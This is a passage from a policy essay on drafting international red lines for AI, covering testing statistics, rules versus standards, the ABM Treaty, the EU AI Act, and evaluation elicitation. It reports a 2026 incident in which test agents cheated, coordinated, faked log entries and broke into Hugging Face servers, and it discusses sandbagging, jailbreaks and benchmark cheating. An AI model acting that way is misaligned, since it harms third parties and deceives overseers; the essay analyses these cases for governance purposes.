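(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A thousand clean trials therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3 percent. A bound of one in a million requires about three million clean trials. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need about 4.7 million trials.

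The same calculation helps interpret published results. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the public version, did so in 48 percent of cases, and Astra in 0 percent. That is a large improvement at almost any sample size, but a zero from 100 trials is compatible with a true rate as high as nearly 3 percent, and from 1,000 trials, 0.3 percent.

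Three million trials are feasible for short tasks. A thousand instances running in parallel can finish them in about three weeks if each trial takes ten minutes, but need more than eight years if each takes a day. An agent also has the most opportunity to hide something in long tasks.

The trials must also be independent. Running one scenario a million times reveals little about other scenarios. Trials are also not independent if the instances communicate, as the agents did in July.

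The formula also assumes that the testers notice every failure, which is a poor assumption for deception. If they catch only half of the lies, the bound doubles to 6/n. If they don't know what share they catch, they can't calculate a bound. A developer can reduce this problem by building tests around facts it can check later, such as whether the model visited a server whose visitors are all recorded separately.

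Even a perfect result covers only inputs like the ones the developer sampled. The OECD article notes that attackers deliberately search for and find jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. A prompt that works every time may be so unusual that it would never appear in three million ordinary trials, and once someone publishes it, anyone can use it. Statistical testing can therefore support a claim about ordinary use, but not the claim that a system will never deceive its overseers. The formal proof that Russell and his co-authors prefer could in principle cover every input, but for deception it would need a mathematical description of what an overseer believes.

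## Writing the lines in advance or settling them case by case

The draft clauses on replication and deception set their numbers before any violation has occurred. The alternative is to agree only on a broad prohibition, such as a ban on releasing AI systems that put other countries in unreasonable danger, and leave the details to precedent. Lawyers call a provision a rule if its content is set in advance, and a standard if its content is decided when someone judges a case.

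### Kaplow's comparison of costs

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) treats the choice largely as a question of cost. A rule usually costs more to write, because its drafters have to study the subject and choose a limit before anyone acts. A standard costs more each time someone applies it, because nobody has done that work yet. Which is cheaper therefore depends on the number of cases.

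Suppose a rule takes 100 hours to write and 1 hour to apply to each case, while a standard takes no time to write but 6 hours to apply to each case. After n cases, the rule has taken 100 + n hours and the standard 6n. The totals are equal at 20 cases, and the rule saves 5 hours on each case after that.

Kaplow counts the effort of people checking beforehand whether they may do something, as well as the effort of adjudicators afterwards. Counting both makes a large difference for AI. If six developers each make five release decisions a year and check every one against the red line, the rule saves as much effort as it took to write within eight months. If only disputes that reach an adjudicator count, and there are two a year, recovering that effort takes ten years, and few clauses about AI will stay useful that long.

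The cases also have to be alike for rules to cost less than a standard. If twenty cases fall into four unrelated kinds, and each kind needs its own rule at a cost of 100, the rules cost 420 in total and the standard costs 120.

Nobody knows how many cases there would be. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), which reviews the AI Act's prohibitions, counted 3,791 incidents in the OECD's AI incident monitor between January 2024 and May 2025, more than 200 a month. But the monitor relies mostly on press reports worldwide, and its summaries were often too short for the Commission to classify an incident. Few of these incidents are likely to resemble the dangers that campaigners want red lines for.

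Drafters should not leave rare catastrophes to a standard just because frequency favors writing rules for common problems such as fake nude images. The calculation so far leaves out the harm people do when they misjudge what the law requires. Kaplow also points out that people are more likely to obey a law if they can find out cheaply how it applies to them. Suppose a developer working under the standard gets the answer wrong once in fifty decisions, and each error does 1,000 worth of harm. That adds an average of 20 to the cost of each decision. If the rule prevents these errors, it pays for itself after four decisions.

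### Precedent and its limits in international courts

The best argument for precedent is that drafters can't foresee the facts. In 2024 hardly anyone would have written a clause about agents that leave a hacking test and attack another company to get the answers. Under a broad standard, an adjudicator could have judged whether OpenAI's containment was reasonable in the July 2026 attack, given what the company knew. Rules written in advance also catch some harmless cases and miss some harmful ones, and states can take years to amend them.

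If the first decision settles every later case of the same kind, precedent costs very little. In the example, the first case costs 6 and the next nineteen cost 1 each, for a total of 25, compared with 120 under the rule. In practice, the first decision would cost more than 6, because the adjudicator would have to do much of the research that the drafters had skipped. Precedent could still cost less than the rule, provided that later adjudicators follow the decision.

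Under Article 59 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, a judgment binds only the parties, and only in that particular case. The Court usually follows its earlier reasoning, and others may adopt it, as the *Tallinn Manual* adopted the "scale and effects" test from the Nicaragua judgment. But the United States refused to take part in the main stage of the Nicaragua case, and forty years later governments still disagree about whether the test covers purely economic harm. Companies cannot be parties, so a dispute about a company's model would reach the Court only if one government brought a claim against another that had accepted the Court's jurisdiction.

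States could create a special AI tribunal and make its decisions binding on every member. Even then, someone would have to cross the line before the tribunal could say where it was. Waiting for a violation is tolerable for a break-in that does little damage, but not for an engineered pathogen or a system that nobody can shut down. It is also hard on the first developer to cross the line, who would learn the limit only when convicted. The tribunal could apply the limit only to future cases, but then the first serious harm would go unpunished.

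### How two governments defined "tested in an ABM mode"

Governments can also agree among themselves on what a treaty means, without going to court or waiting for a breach. The longest such effort concerned missile defence.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, restricted defences against long-range nuclear missiles. It allowed defences against aircraft and shorter-range missiles, but each side promised not to make these defences capable of countering long-range missiles or to test them "in an ABM mode". The treaty's definition of an ABM system also included interceptors "of a type tested in an ABM mode".

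According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, the treaty defined neither this phrase nor "strategic ballistic missile". The United States announced its own definition when it signed. An interceptor would meet that definition, for instance, if it was tested at an altitude that made no sense for air defence.

The treaty also provided for a Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments could discuss compliance. Six years later, they agreed on a definition of testing "in an ABM mode" in the commission's *Agreed Statement Regarding Certain Provisions of Articles II, IV, and VI*. An interceptor had been tested in this mode if, guided by an ABM radar, it had engaged a strategic missile or a target that flew like one, whether or not it hit. Early-warning radars did not count, nor did an ordinary radar that was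 doing its normal job when a missile happened to pass through its field of view. The negotiators deliberately left some questions open. If either side built interceptors that needed no radar, or if it was unclear whether a particular tracking radar counted, the matter would go back to the commission.

In June 1985 the Standing Consultative Commission (1985) dealt with another source of confusion. Each side agreed not to launch ABM interceptors from a test range, or strategic missiles towards it, while air-defence equipment was operating there. Observers would have less reason to suspect that the equipment was taking part in an ABM test. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 1978 statement was still classified in 2000, so outsiders could not use its definitions.

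A few months later the two governments were arguing about the word "currently" in the same article, which described an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. In October 1985 the Reagan administration, which wanted to develop defences based in space, adopted a broad reading under which the ban on developing and testing such defences covered only the technologies of 1972. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* supported this reading, citing a separate agreed statement on future technologies and the negotiators' testimony to Congress. Critics such as Senator Sam Nunn defended the narrow reading, arguing that "currently" showed the list was only an illustration and that the treaty covered any system built to counter strategic missiles.

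Neither reading was absurd, but the broad one was very convenient. Another Heritage Foundation paper, *Weighing the Evidence*, objected that the narrow reading kept the United States from testing space-based interceptors under real conditions. The Clinton administration returned to the narrow reading in 1993.

By then the definition had a new problem. In 1972 the two governments had treated a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres as strategic. Both countries had since retired such missiles, while China had a regional missile with a range of 3,500 kilometres. If a range of 1,400 kilometres still made a missile strategic, a defence against regional missiles could count as an ABM system even if it was almost useless against modern strategic missiles.

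The United States proposed to count an interceptor only if it had demonstrated that it could destroy a target travelling faster than 5 kilometres per second. Russia wanted to set the target speed at 3 kilometres per second, limit the interceptor's own speed to the same figure, and require no demonstration, since a system might be able to stop Russian missiles without having been tested against them. Drafters of an AI capability threshold must also choose between counting what a system has done in a test and what it could probably do. National programmes also influenced the proposed speeds. The American army's new interceptor reportedly flew at about 2.8 kilometres per second and would have met the Russian limit, but two options for the navy flew at more than 4.

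In September 1997 the United States and Russia reached a compromise on which regional missile defences the ABM Treaty allowed, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed it as well. No regional defence could be tested against targets faster than 5 kilometres per second or with ranges above 3,500 kilometres. Defences that met these limits would comply with the treaty if their interceptors were slower than 3 kilometres per second. The parties banned basing faster interceptors in space but otherwise left each state to judge its own compliance. They therefore agreed on a numerical test only for slower interceptors, the easier half of the dispute. The agreements never entered into force, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

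Unlike precedent, a later agreement can fix a definition before anyone has committed a breach. But it requires a standing forum and two governments that both want an answer. A government that benefits from the ambiguity can keep arguing, as happened with "currently" and with a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk. The process is also slow. The commission took six years to produce its first definition, and the numerical limits came after a quarter of a century. An AI treaty with dozens of members would probably be slower still, unless they let a technical body adopt definitions without a new round of ratification. Governments would probably also ask for thresholds just above whatever their own companies are building.

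### Article 5 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union combines fixed prohibitions with examples. Article 5 of its AI Act bans a short list of practices, including harmful manipulation, social scoring and, except for medical or safety reasons, emotion recognition at work and in schools. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the Act as the first law to draw red lines for AI. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says that applying the list requires a case-by-case assessment. Much of Article 5 therefore works as a standard, although it looks like a set of rules.

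The European Commission issued its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) to make the bans in Article 5 of the AI Act more predictable, two days after they began to apply in February 2025. For each ban, the guidelines explain the components, give practical examples and describe what falls outside it, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret Article 5 authoritatively.

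Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) gives examples of what falls on each side of the red line on social scoring. An insurer crosses it by using people's spending and other financial information to decide whether they can have life insurance, while certain kinds of credit scoring are lawful. Both practices rate people by their finances, and the difference seems to be whether the information is relevant to the decision and whether other laws allow the scoring. If a landlord screened tenants by analysing their card payments, the landlord could cite the credit example because missed rent is relevant, and the tenant could cite the insurance example because restaurant bills are not. A third example, about housing, would help more here than a longer definition.

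Article 5 has so far produced little precedent. The bans took effect in February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them did not apply until 2 August 2026. In the Commission's review, most member states saw no need to change the list of bans and repeatedly mentioned the lack of concrete cases. One state suggested considering a ban on AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware. The Commission said existing laws seemed to cover the risk, but promised to monitor it. The states gave these views in 2025, well before the attack on Hugging Face.

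Enforcement since August has mostly concerned other parts of the law. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm for general-purpose AI, sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. They covered model security, copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Court of Justice has apparently not ruled on any of the prohibitions yet.

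Legislators did add a ban without waiting for a ruling. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent, as well as systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The wording, reproduced in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), is fairly precise. For example, consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission questioned Google, Apple and Meta about "nudification" apps, but under a different law, the Digital Services Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Draft guidelines on the new ban are open for comment until 8 January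 2027, so companies again have to obey a prohibition before its official examples are final.

### Deciding hypothetical cases before a breach

States could get some of the benefits of precedent by jointly deciding hypothetical cases. They would annex these cases to the treaty, each with its facts, a verdict and a reason, and adjudicators would have to decide similar cases the same way. The OECD article's method already uses case studies to narrow the grey area between two clear boundaries, and annexing them would give the results legal force.

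The ABM negotiators did this once on a small scale. In May 1971 the American side said that, in its view, a ban on developing mobile ABM systems would rule out deploying any launcher or radar that was not of a permanent, fixed type. It later asked whether the Soviet side agreed, and in April 1972, a few weeks before the signing, the Soviet delegation replied that there was "a general common understanding on this matter". The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces the exchange. The word "general" left some room for argument, but the two sides had clarified how the ban applied to a whole class of equipment without either having to build it first.

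Cases are most useful in pairs that differ in a single fact, because the pair then shows which fact matters. For a treaty that forbade the release of agents that enter computers without permission, the bank might include these:

| Invented case | Possible verdict |
|---|---|
| An agent logs in to a stranger's server with a leaked password | Crossed |
| The agent opens a file on that server that the owner had published by mistake | Not crossed |
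| A tester gives an agent the wrong address, and it breaks into an outside company | Not crossed, though the tester may be liable |
| An agent has the right address but breaks into the outside company because the test answers are there | Crossed |

The last case resembles the July attack. Real incidents are a good basis for such cases, because governments can change a few facts and agree on a verdict for the future without finding a particular company guilty. That should make agreement easier, although governments will still recognise the company.

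Invented cases have weaknesses too. Their writers can only include situations they can imagine, so a bank of cases, like a rule, can miss what nobody foresaw. The facts of an invented case are given, whereas the parties to a real dispute often disagree mainly about what happened, as they did after the Salisbury poisoning. A government may also vote for whatever verdict suits its own industry. But a bank is much easier to extend than a treaty, and when governments can't agree on a case, they learn exactly where their text is unclear.

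Researchers could test whether a bank of decided cases works without waiting for a breach. They could give a clause and thirty decided cases to two panels of lawyers and engineers from rival countries, then ask each panel to judge ten new cases separately. The new cases would have to be hard, because any two panels would agree on an easy one, such as a stolen password. Two panels that tossed coins would agree on all ten about once in a thousand attempts. Other panels would judge the cases with only the clause, or with a detailed rule that includes numbers. If the panels with the bank agreed about as often as those with the detailed rule, and more often than those with only the clause, drafters could leave more of the text general.

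Regulators could inform the rest of the choice by counting how many release decisions a year come close to each proposed line, and how many of those raise the same question. The first decisions under Article 5 will also help, especially if authorities in two member states judge similar systems separately. If they reach opposite verdicts using the same guidelines, non-binding examples are probably not enough.

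## What a prohibition attaches to: weights, systems, instances or people

Drafters have to decide what can cross a red line, whether they fix the limit in advance or leave the details to precedent. The prohibition could attach to a model's weights, a deployed system, a single instance, or a person or company.

| Object | What counts as a breach | Main evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The file contains a forbidden capability | Tests with the safeguards removed | Delete or lock up every copy |
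| Deployed system | The product does something forbidden with its real tools and safeguards in place | Tests of the product as customers receive it | Change the safeguards, tools or access rights |
| Instance | One running copy commits a forbidden act | That copy's activity log | Stop it |
| Person or company | Someone builds, releases or uses AI in a forbidden way | Decisions, contracts and internal messages | Fine, prosecute or withdraw a licence |

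Deleting the weights is a drastic remedy because it also shuts down every harmless product that depends on them. Stopping an instance causes almost no disruption, but the operator can start another from the same weights a second later.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as "two configurations" of one model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards against certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards for approved work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and only certain American organisations can use it, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

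Suppose a treaty banned AI that can break into a well-defended company network, and the model behind both Fable and Mythos could do this. If the ban applied to weights, Fable's safeguards would not matter, because both products use the same weights. If it applied to deployed systems, inspectors would test each product separately. Fable would pass as long as its safeguards held. Mythos would probably fail, unless the treaty counted customer vetting as a safeguard.

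The best argument for a line on weights is that a thief can run a stolen model without its safeguards. In June, Anthropic explained that Fable 5 had safeguards that sent queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Someone who stole only Fable's weights would not get that routing. But a line on weights ignores the safeguards developers add, and it would take Mythos away from the security teams it is meant for.

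Fable 5 also shows that one deployed system can contain two sets of weights. If the system had given a forbidden answer, an adjudicator applying a red line that applies to weights would first have to find out which model wrote the answer.

### Open weights that someone else modifies

A red line that applies to deployed systems can miss a developer that publishes its model's weights, because that developer may release only the weights and never deploy a system. For example, a company might publish a model trained to refuse requests for help with nerve agents. Someone else could then train it to stop refusing, and a third party could connect it to tools and sell access.

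When a stranger modifies a company's published model and the result has a forbidden chemistry capability, who crossed a line on weights depends on what the stranger changed. If the capability was already in the weights, the company crossed the line by publishing them. If the stranger added it through further training, the company's weights were harmless and the stranger crossed the line. Many cases will fall somewhere in between, so a drafter could use a cost test, such as holding the company responsible for any capability that others can bring out for less than 1 percent of the original training cost. For a model that cost $50 million to train, an inspectorate could give a team the weights and $500,000 and see which forbidden capabilities it can bring out.

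A ban on a model's weights must also cover any weights derived from them. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) compares an AI agent whose parts change over time to the ship of Theseus, whose owners eventually replace every plank. A little further training can change nearly every number in a weights file while leaving the model's abilities almost intact, so a ban on one exact file would be easy to evade.

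No remedy works well after a model's weights are published. Nobody can delete every copy of a file that thousands of people have downloaded, and a stranger who downloaded it may be impossible to find. This is the strongest argument for attaching a red line to weights and applying it before release.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack raises the same choice for a model that its developer never released. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the attack from messages and transcripts (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

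OpenAI ran its hacking test with some safeguards switched off. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, intending to keep them isolated from one another. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, and some of these agents looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July one agent began leaving messages in a software service the agents shared. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

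Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary that within four hours the agents had a way to produce the right answer to any task. They could have submitted it and passed, but they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had got the answer, so they spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. On 10 July an agent found login details for Hugging Face that users had left exposed online. The next day agents got into the company's servers, and about 700 took part in the attack. Their main aim was to learn how the scoring worked, so calling the attack a theft of test answers is only partly right.

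The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. Many of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators do not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after an alert about its own systems. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95 percent of the agents in the attack to a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5 percent to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product.

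Their evidence has limits. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and made mistakes. The agents' faked log entries also affect about 7 percent of the transcripts, although the ones the investigators found were all small tests.

### One breach or 700

If the line applies to weights, there were at most two breaches, one for each model. The research model would have crossed the line when OpenAI finished training it, and the attack only revealed this. The case against Sol is weaker because one Sol agent got into a server by repeating a technique that another agent had already used, which doesn't show that Sol could devise one itself.

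OpenAI applied the remedy for weights to the research model. By 23 July it had shut down the model's whole family and locked up the weights, and two days later it stopped all work on models derived from it. But locking up the first model's weights would not have prevented an incident on 19 July, when a different internal model found keys and code left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's own systems.

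If the line applies to systems, the number of breaches depends on what counts as one system. The whole test, including the shared software service, could be one system with one breach. OpenAI could object that it set up each agent separately, which would make about 700 systems. In either case, the public version of Sol is a different system and would not be in breach. It has filters for hacking requests that OpenAI switched off for the test, and Wijk and colleagues think these would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

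If a red line applied to instances, an adjudicator would have to examine about 700 possible breaches. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in. The others might have done nothing wrong. Some participants broke into servers, while others only read data that another agent had taken. Telling the agents apart would also take work, because one accidentally impersonated another, and the agent that started the message board handed its research to a successor with the same task. Any remedy against the instances would have come too late for many of them, because they had stopped running eight days before OpenAI knew what they had done.

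If the red line applies to companies, OpenAI is the obvious one to judge, but the number of breaches depends on what the line prohibits. Failing to contain its agents could be one breach. Entering other people's computers could be at least two, because the agents broke into both Hugging Face's systems and an application that someone else was running on a cloud service. An adjudicator could instead look at the company's decisions. OpenAI reports that on 27 June staff traced suspicious activity to an earlier run of the same test and advised that it did not have to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this kind of failure among its main findings. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The absence of malicious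 intent would matter much more for an offence that requires intent than for a duty to contain the agents.

How breaches are counted matters most if each one carries its own penalty. At €1 million per breach, OpenAI would owe €1 million or €700 million for the same damage, depending on the count. Counting instances seems the worst choice, because a developer can often do the same job with one long-running instance or hundreds of short ones. Counting victims is closer to what people want the red line to prevent.

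### What a group can do that one instance can't

A group can cross a line that none of its members crosses alone. If a treaty set the limit at copying a million private records, 700 instances could exceed it by copying 2,000 each, for a total of 1.4 million.

Sharing discoveries also increases what each member can do. As with repeated attempts at self-replication, the chance of at least one success rises quickly with the number of instances trying. If one instance has a 1 in 200 chance of finding a way into a network, the chance that at least one of 700 independent instances succeeds is about 97 percent, and the others can then use what it found.

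The July agents worked this way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

Treating the agents as a group makes little difference to a ban on unauthorised entry, because individual agents broke in themselves. It could matter for a ban on taking control of a company's infrastructure, but the record is unclear. OpenAI's timeline describes different agents taking successive steps, while elsewhere OpenAI attributes the main chain of the break-in to "an instance" of the research model. This may just be loose wording, but if the ban applied to single instances, whether one instance or several took those steps would decide whether the line was crossed.

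Arbel and colleagues point out that under company law, a corporation can be responsible for wrongdoing by its staff even when nobody knows which employee did it. A treaty could treat a group of communicating instances the same way and hold their operator responsible for the combined result.

### Why a duty on people still has to describe the machine

Many lawyers would apply prohibitions only to legal persons, meaning human beings and organisations such as companies and states. A model can't be a party to a treaty, pay compensation or defend itself before a tribunal. Deleting its weights may prevent further harm but does little to deter a company that can train a replacement. Arbel and colleagues quote the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who sees the key question as how to divide rights and duties among human beings. On this view, a clause that begins "No AI system shall" should begin "No developer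 shall". Whether a state is responsible for what its companies do is a separate question.

People should answer for a breach, but the prohibition still has to describe the machine. A law against selling cars with bad brakes binds the manufacturer, but it also needs a maximum stopping distance. Similarly, "No developer shall release a dangerous system" makes developers liable without defining what counts as dangerous. The drafters have to choose whether to test the weights, the product or the conduct of its instances.

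Arbel and colleagues go further, arguing that law should also act on AI agents directly because agents make many decisions that no human reviews. They propose an "A-corp", a kind of company run by AI systems and owned by identifiable humans, which could lose its money and computing power if it broke the law. The penalty works only if it falls on whatever has the goal. They compare this to punishing identical twins, where punishment deters nobody if one twin always takes the blame and the other does not care.

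The July attack gives this proposal mixed support. The agents did respond to an expected penalty, disqualification by the scorer for cheating, but they did so by trying to fake the evidence. Some were also willing to fail for the benefit of the group, so penalties on single instances might have achieved little. The A-corp looks more useful for tracing an attack to its owner. An agent that breaks into a server is unlikely to present its company's digital certificate, but the computers it runs on would still belong to someone.

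### A clause that specifies its object

A workable text would probably use different objects for different dangers, and always name a person who must answer:

> (1) No one may publish a model's weights if the test in the Annex, run without safeguards, finds a capability listed there. (2) No one may operate an AI system that enters another party's computers without permission. A system includes its tools and safeguards, and all of the operator's instances that exchange information, whether or not the operator intended them to. (3) Anyone who modifies a model is responsible for the modified version. The original developer is also responsible for any listed capability that others can bring out for less than 1 percent of the original training cost. (4) A system commits one breach for each party whose computers it enters, however many instances take part. (5) The inspectorate may order an operator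 to stop a system, preserve its records and change its safeguards. If that is not enough, it may order the operator to lock up the weights and any weights derived from them.

If the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had a listed capability, Anthropic could not publish the model's weights but could still offer both products. The company that published the nerve-agent model would be responsible along with the stranger if the refusals were easy to remove. In the July attack, OpenAI would have operated one system and committed at least two breaches, one against Hugging Face and one against the owner of the cloud application.

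Paragraph 2 covers only instances run by a single operator, but agents from different companies increasingly work together. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household whose AI assistant asks agents from several companies to improve its internet connection. Months later, investigators find that the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission, and no company accepts that its agent approved the connection. Under the draft, each operator could say that its own instances had only passed on information. The drafters could make every operator responsible for the whole group, but that would punish a company whose agent had only answered a question. They could instead cover only operators that knew, or should have known, what the group was doing, but that would bring back the kind of standard the drafters wanted to replace with a rule.

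## Test results that depend on how hard the evaluators try

A ban on publishing weights that contain a forbidden capability works only if somebody finds the capability before publication. Finding it depends partly on elicitation, or how hard the evaluators try, so two competent teams can test the same weights and get scores on opposite sides of a red line.

### What moves a score

A language model only produces text. A program called a harness gives it the task, connects it to tools and controls how much of its earlier work stays in its input. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol scored so badly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3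 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning, and summarising old material instead of deleting it, raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent with the same model weights.

No single harness suits every model. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared 18 models and found that the choice of harness explained more of the variation in performance at a given price than the choice of model did. On one benchmark, the same change of harness helped some models and hurt others. They mostly compared specialised harnesses with one general one, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere.

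Evaluators also limit how many tokens a model may use on a task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested models with limits far above the usual level. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on both a set of research-level mathematics problems and a set of expert questions, but by only 0.3 points on one software benchmark. Letting models submit more than one answer multiplied scores by between 1.11 and 1.71 on all five benchmarks where the researchers measured it.

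Extra effort by evaluators can greatly raise a model's scores on hacking tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent with 50 million. But extra effort doesn't always raise scores. In February, METR (2026) tested two models on software tasks using harnesses built by the models' developers, and found no significant improvement over its own standard harnesses. Giving one of the models four times as many tokens barely changed the result.

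Test results also depend on the instructions a model is given and on whether it gets further training. Training a model on examples of the task may bring out an ability it wasn't using. This is one of the few remedies for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, for example because it recognises that it is being tested. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), testers could not reliably tell sandbagging models from honest ones. Further training recovered the hidden performance, but it also produced false alarms. Training can improve an honest model too, so a higher score doesn't prove that the model was holding back.

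### The arithmetic of attempts

The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of success in a single attempt. For a task that a model completes 5 percent of the time:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 50 | 92% |

Suppose a treaty forbids models that are "more likely than not" to break into a test network. The same model could be well below that threshold if testers give it ten attempts and above it if they give it fourteen. A threshold that omits the number of attempts therefore has no fixed meaning.

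Published scores should state how many attempts the model was allowed. Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2 percent "within four attempts" on a test of reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled form. A model with a 70 percent chance of success on each attempt would get the same score, if the attempts were independent and the tasks equally hard.

Those conditions often don't hold. An average success rate of 5 percent can mean that a model has a small chance of success on each task, or that it always completes 5 tasks out of 100 and never the others. In the second case, the model would still complete only those 5 tasks after fifty attempts at each one. An adjudicator couldn't tell which case applied unless testers published results for each task.

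The number of attempts a test should allow depends on the danger it tests for. A thief with a copy of a bank's software can try an attack on it hundreds of times in private, and knows at once when one works. Someone making a pathogen may need weeks in a laboratory to learn whether a model's advice was correct. McFadyen and colleagues found that such feedback mattered on the expert questions, where repeated submissions added 25 points if the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 points if it wasn't. A drafter could therefore reasonably allow more attempts in a hacking test than in a biology test.

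A red line could be based on cost, which avoids having to choose a number of attempts. Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI on the cyber tests, proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI's runs cost about $10 each on average, with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that price, a model that succeeds once in twenty attempts costs $200 per success. A treaty could, for example, count the line as crossed when a success costs $1,000 or less, whether that takes a few expensive attempts or many cheap ones. However, an unchanged model could then cross the line because its developer cut prices.

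### One model, two scores, and another with three

In September 2026, the ARC Prize foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 percent with the standard harness, in which the model retains only what it writes down. Astra scored 99.9 percent with a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations. The higher score cost less to obtain, about $19,000 against $26,000, so a spending limit that allowed the first test would also have allowed the second. With the standard harness and a low reasoning effort, Astra scored only 17.5 percent.

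ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result because the standard harness compares models on equal terms, while the other shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. For a red line on a dangerous capability, the result with the developer's features matters more, because customers will use those features and a capable thief could rebuild them. But governments comparing their models with a rival's need the standard result. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on that harness.

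Companies currently want high scores, which is why OpenAI argued for the harness that raised them. If a score of 80 percent triggered a ban, OpenAI would have good reason to defend the standard harness instead.

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June raised a different problem, which was how to score cheating. METR (2026) measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Suppose a treaty drew a line at 24 hours:

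| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Over a 24-hour line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Probably not |
| Attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Probably |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data on several of the long tasks that matter most, and 270 hours is far beyond what its tasks can measure reliably. Even if the treaty specified the usual method, the interval would include values on both sides of the line. METR also believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a small change in the prompt might change the result.

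How testers should score cheating depends on what the red line forbids. A stolen answer is no evidence that a model can do weeks of research by itself. But for a red line on hacking, extracting hidden code from a test environment is some evidence of the forbidden skill, and scoring it as a failure would discard that evidence.

### What a failed test shows

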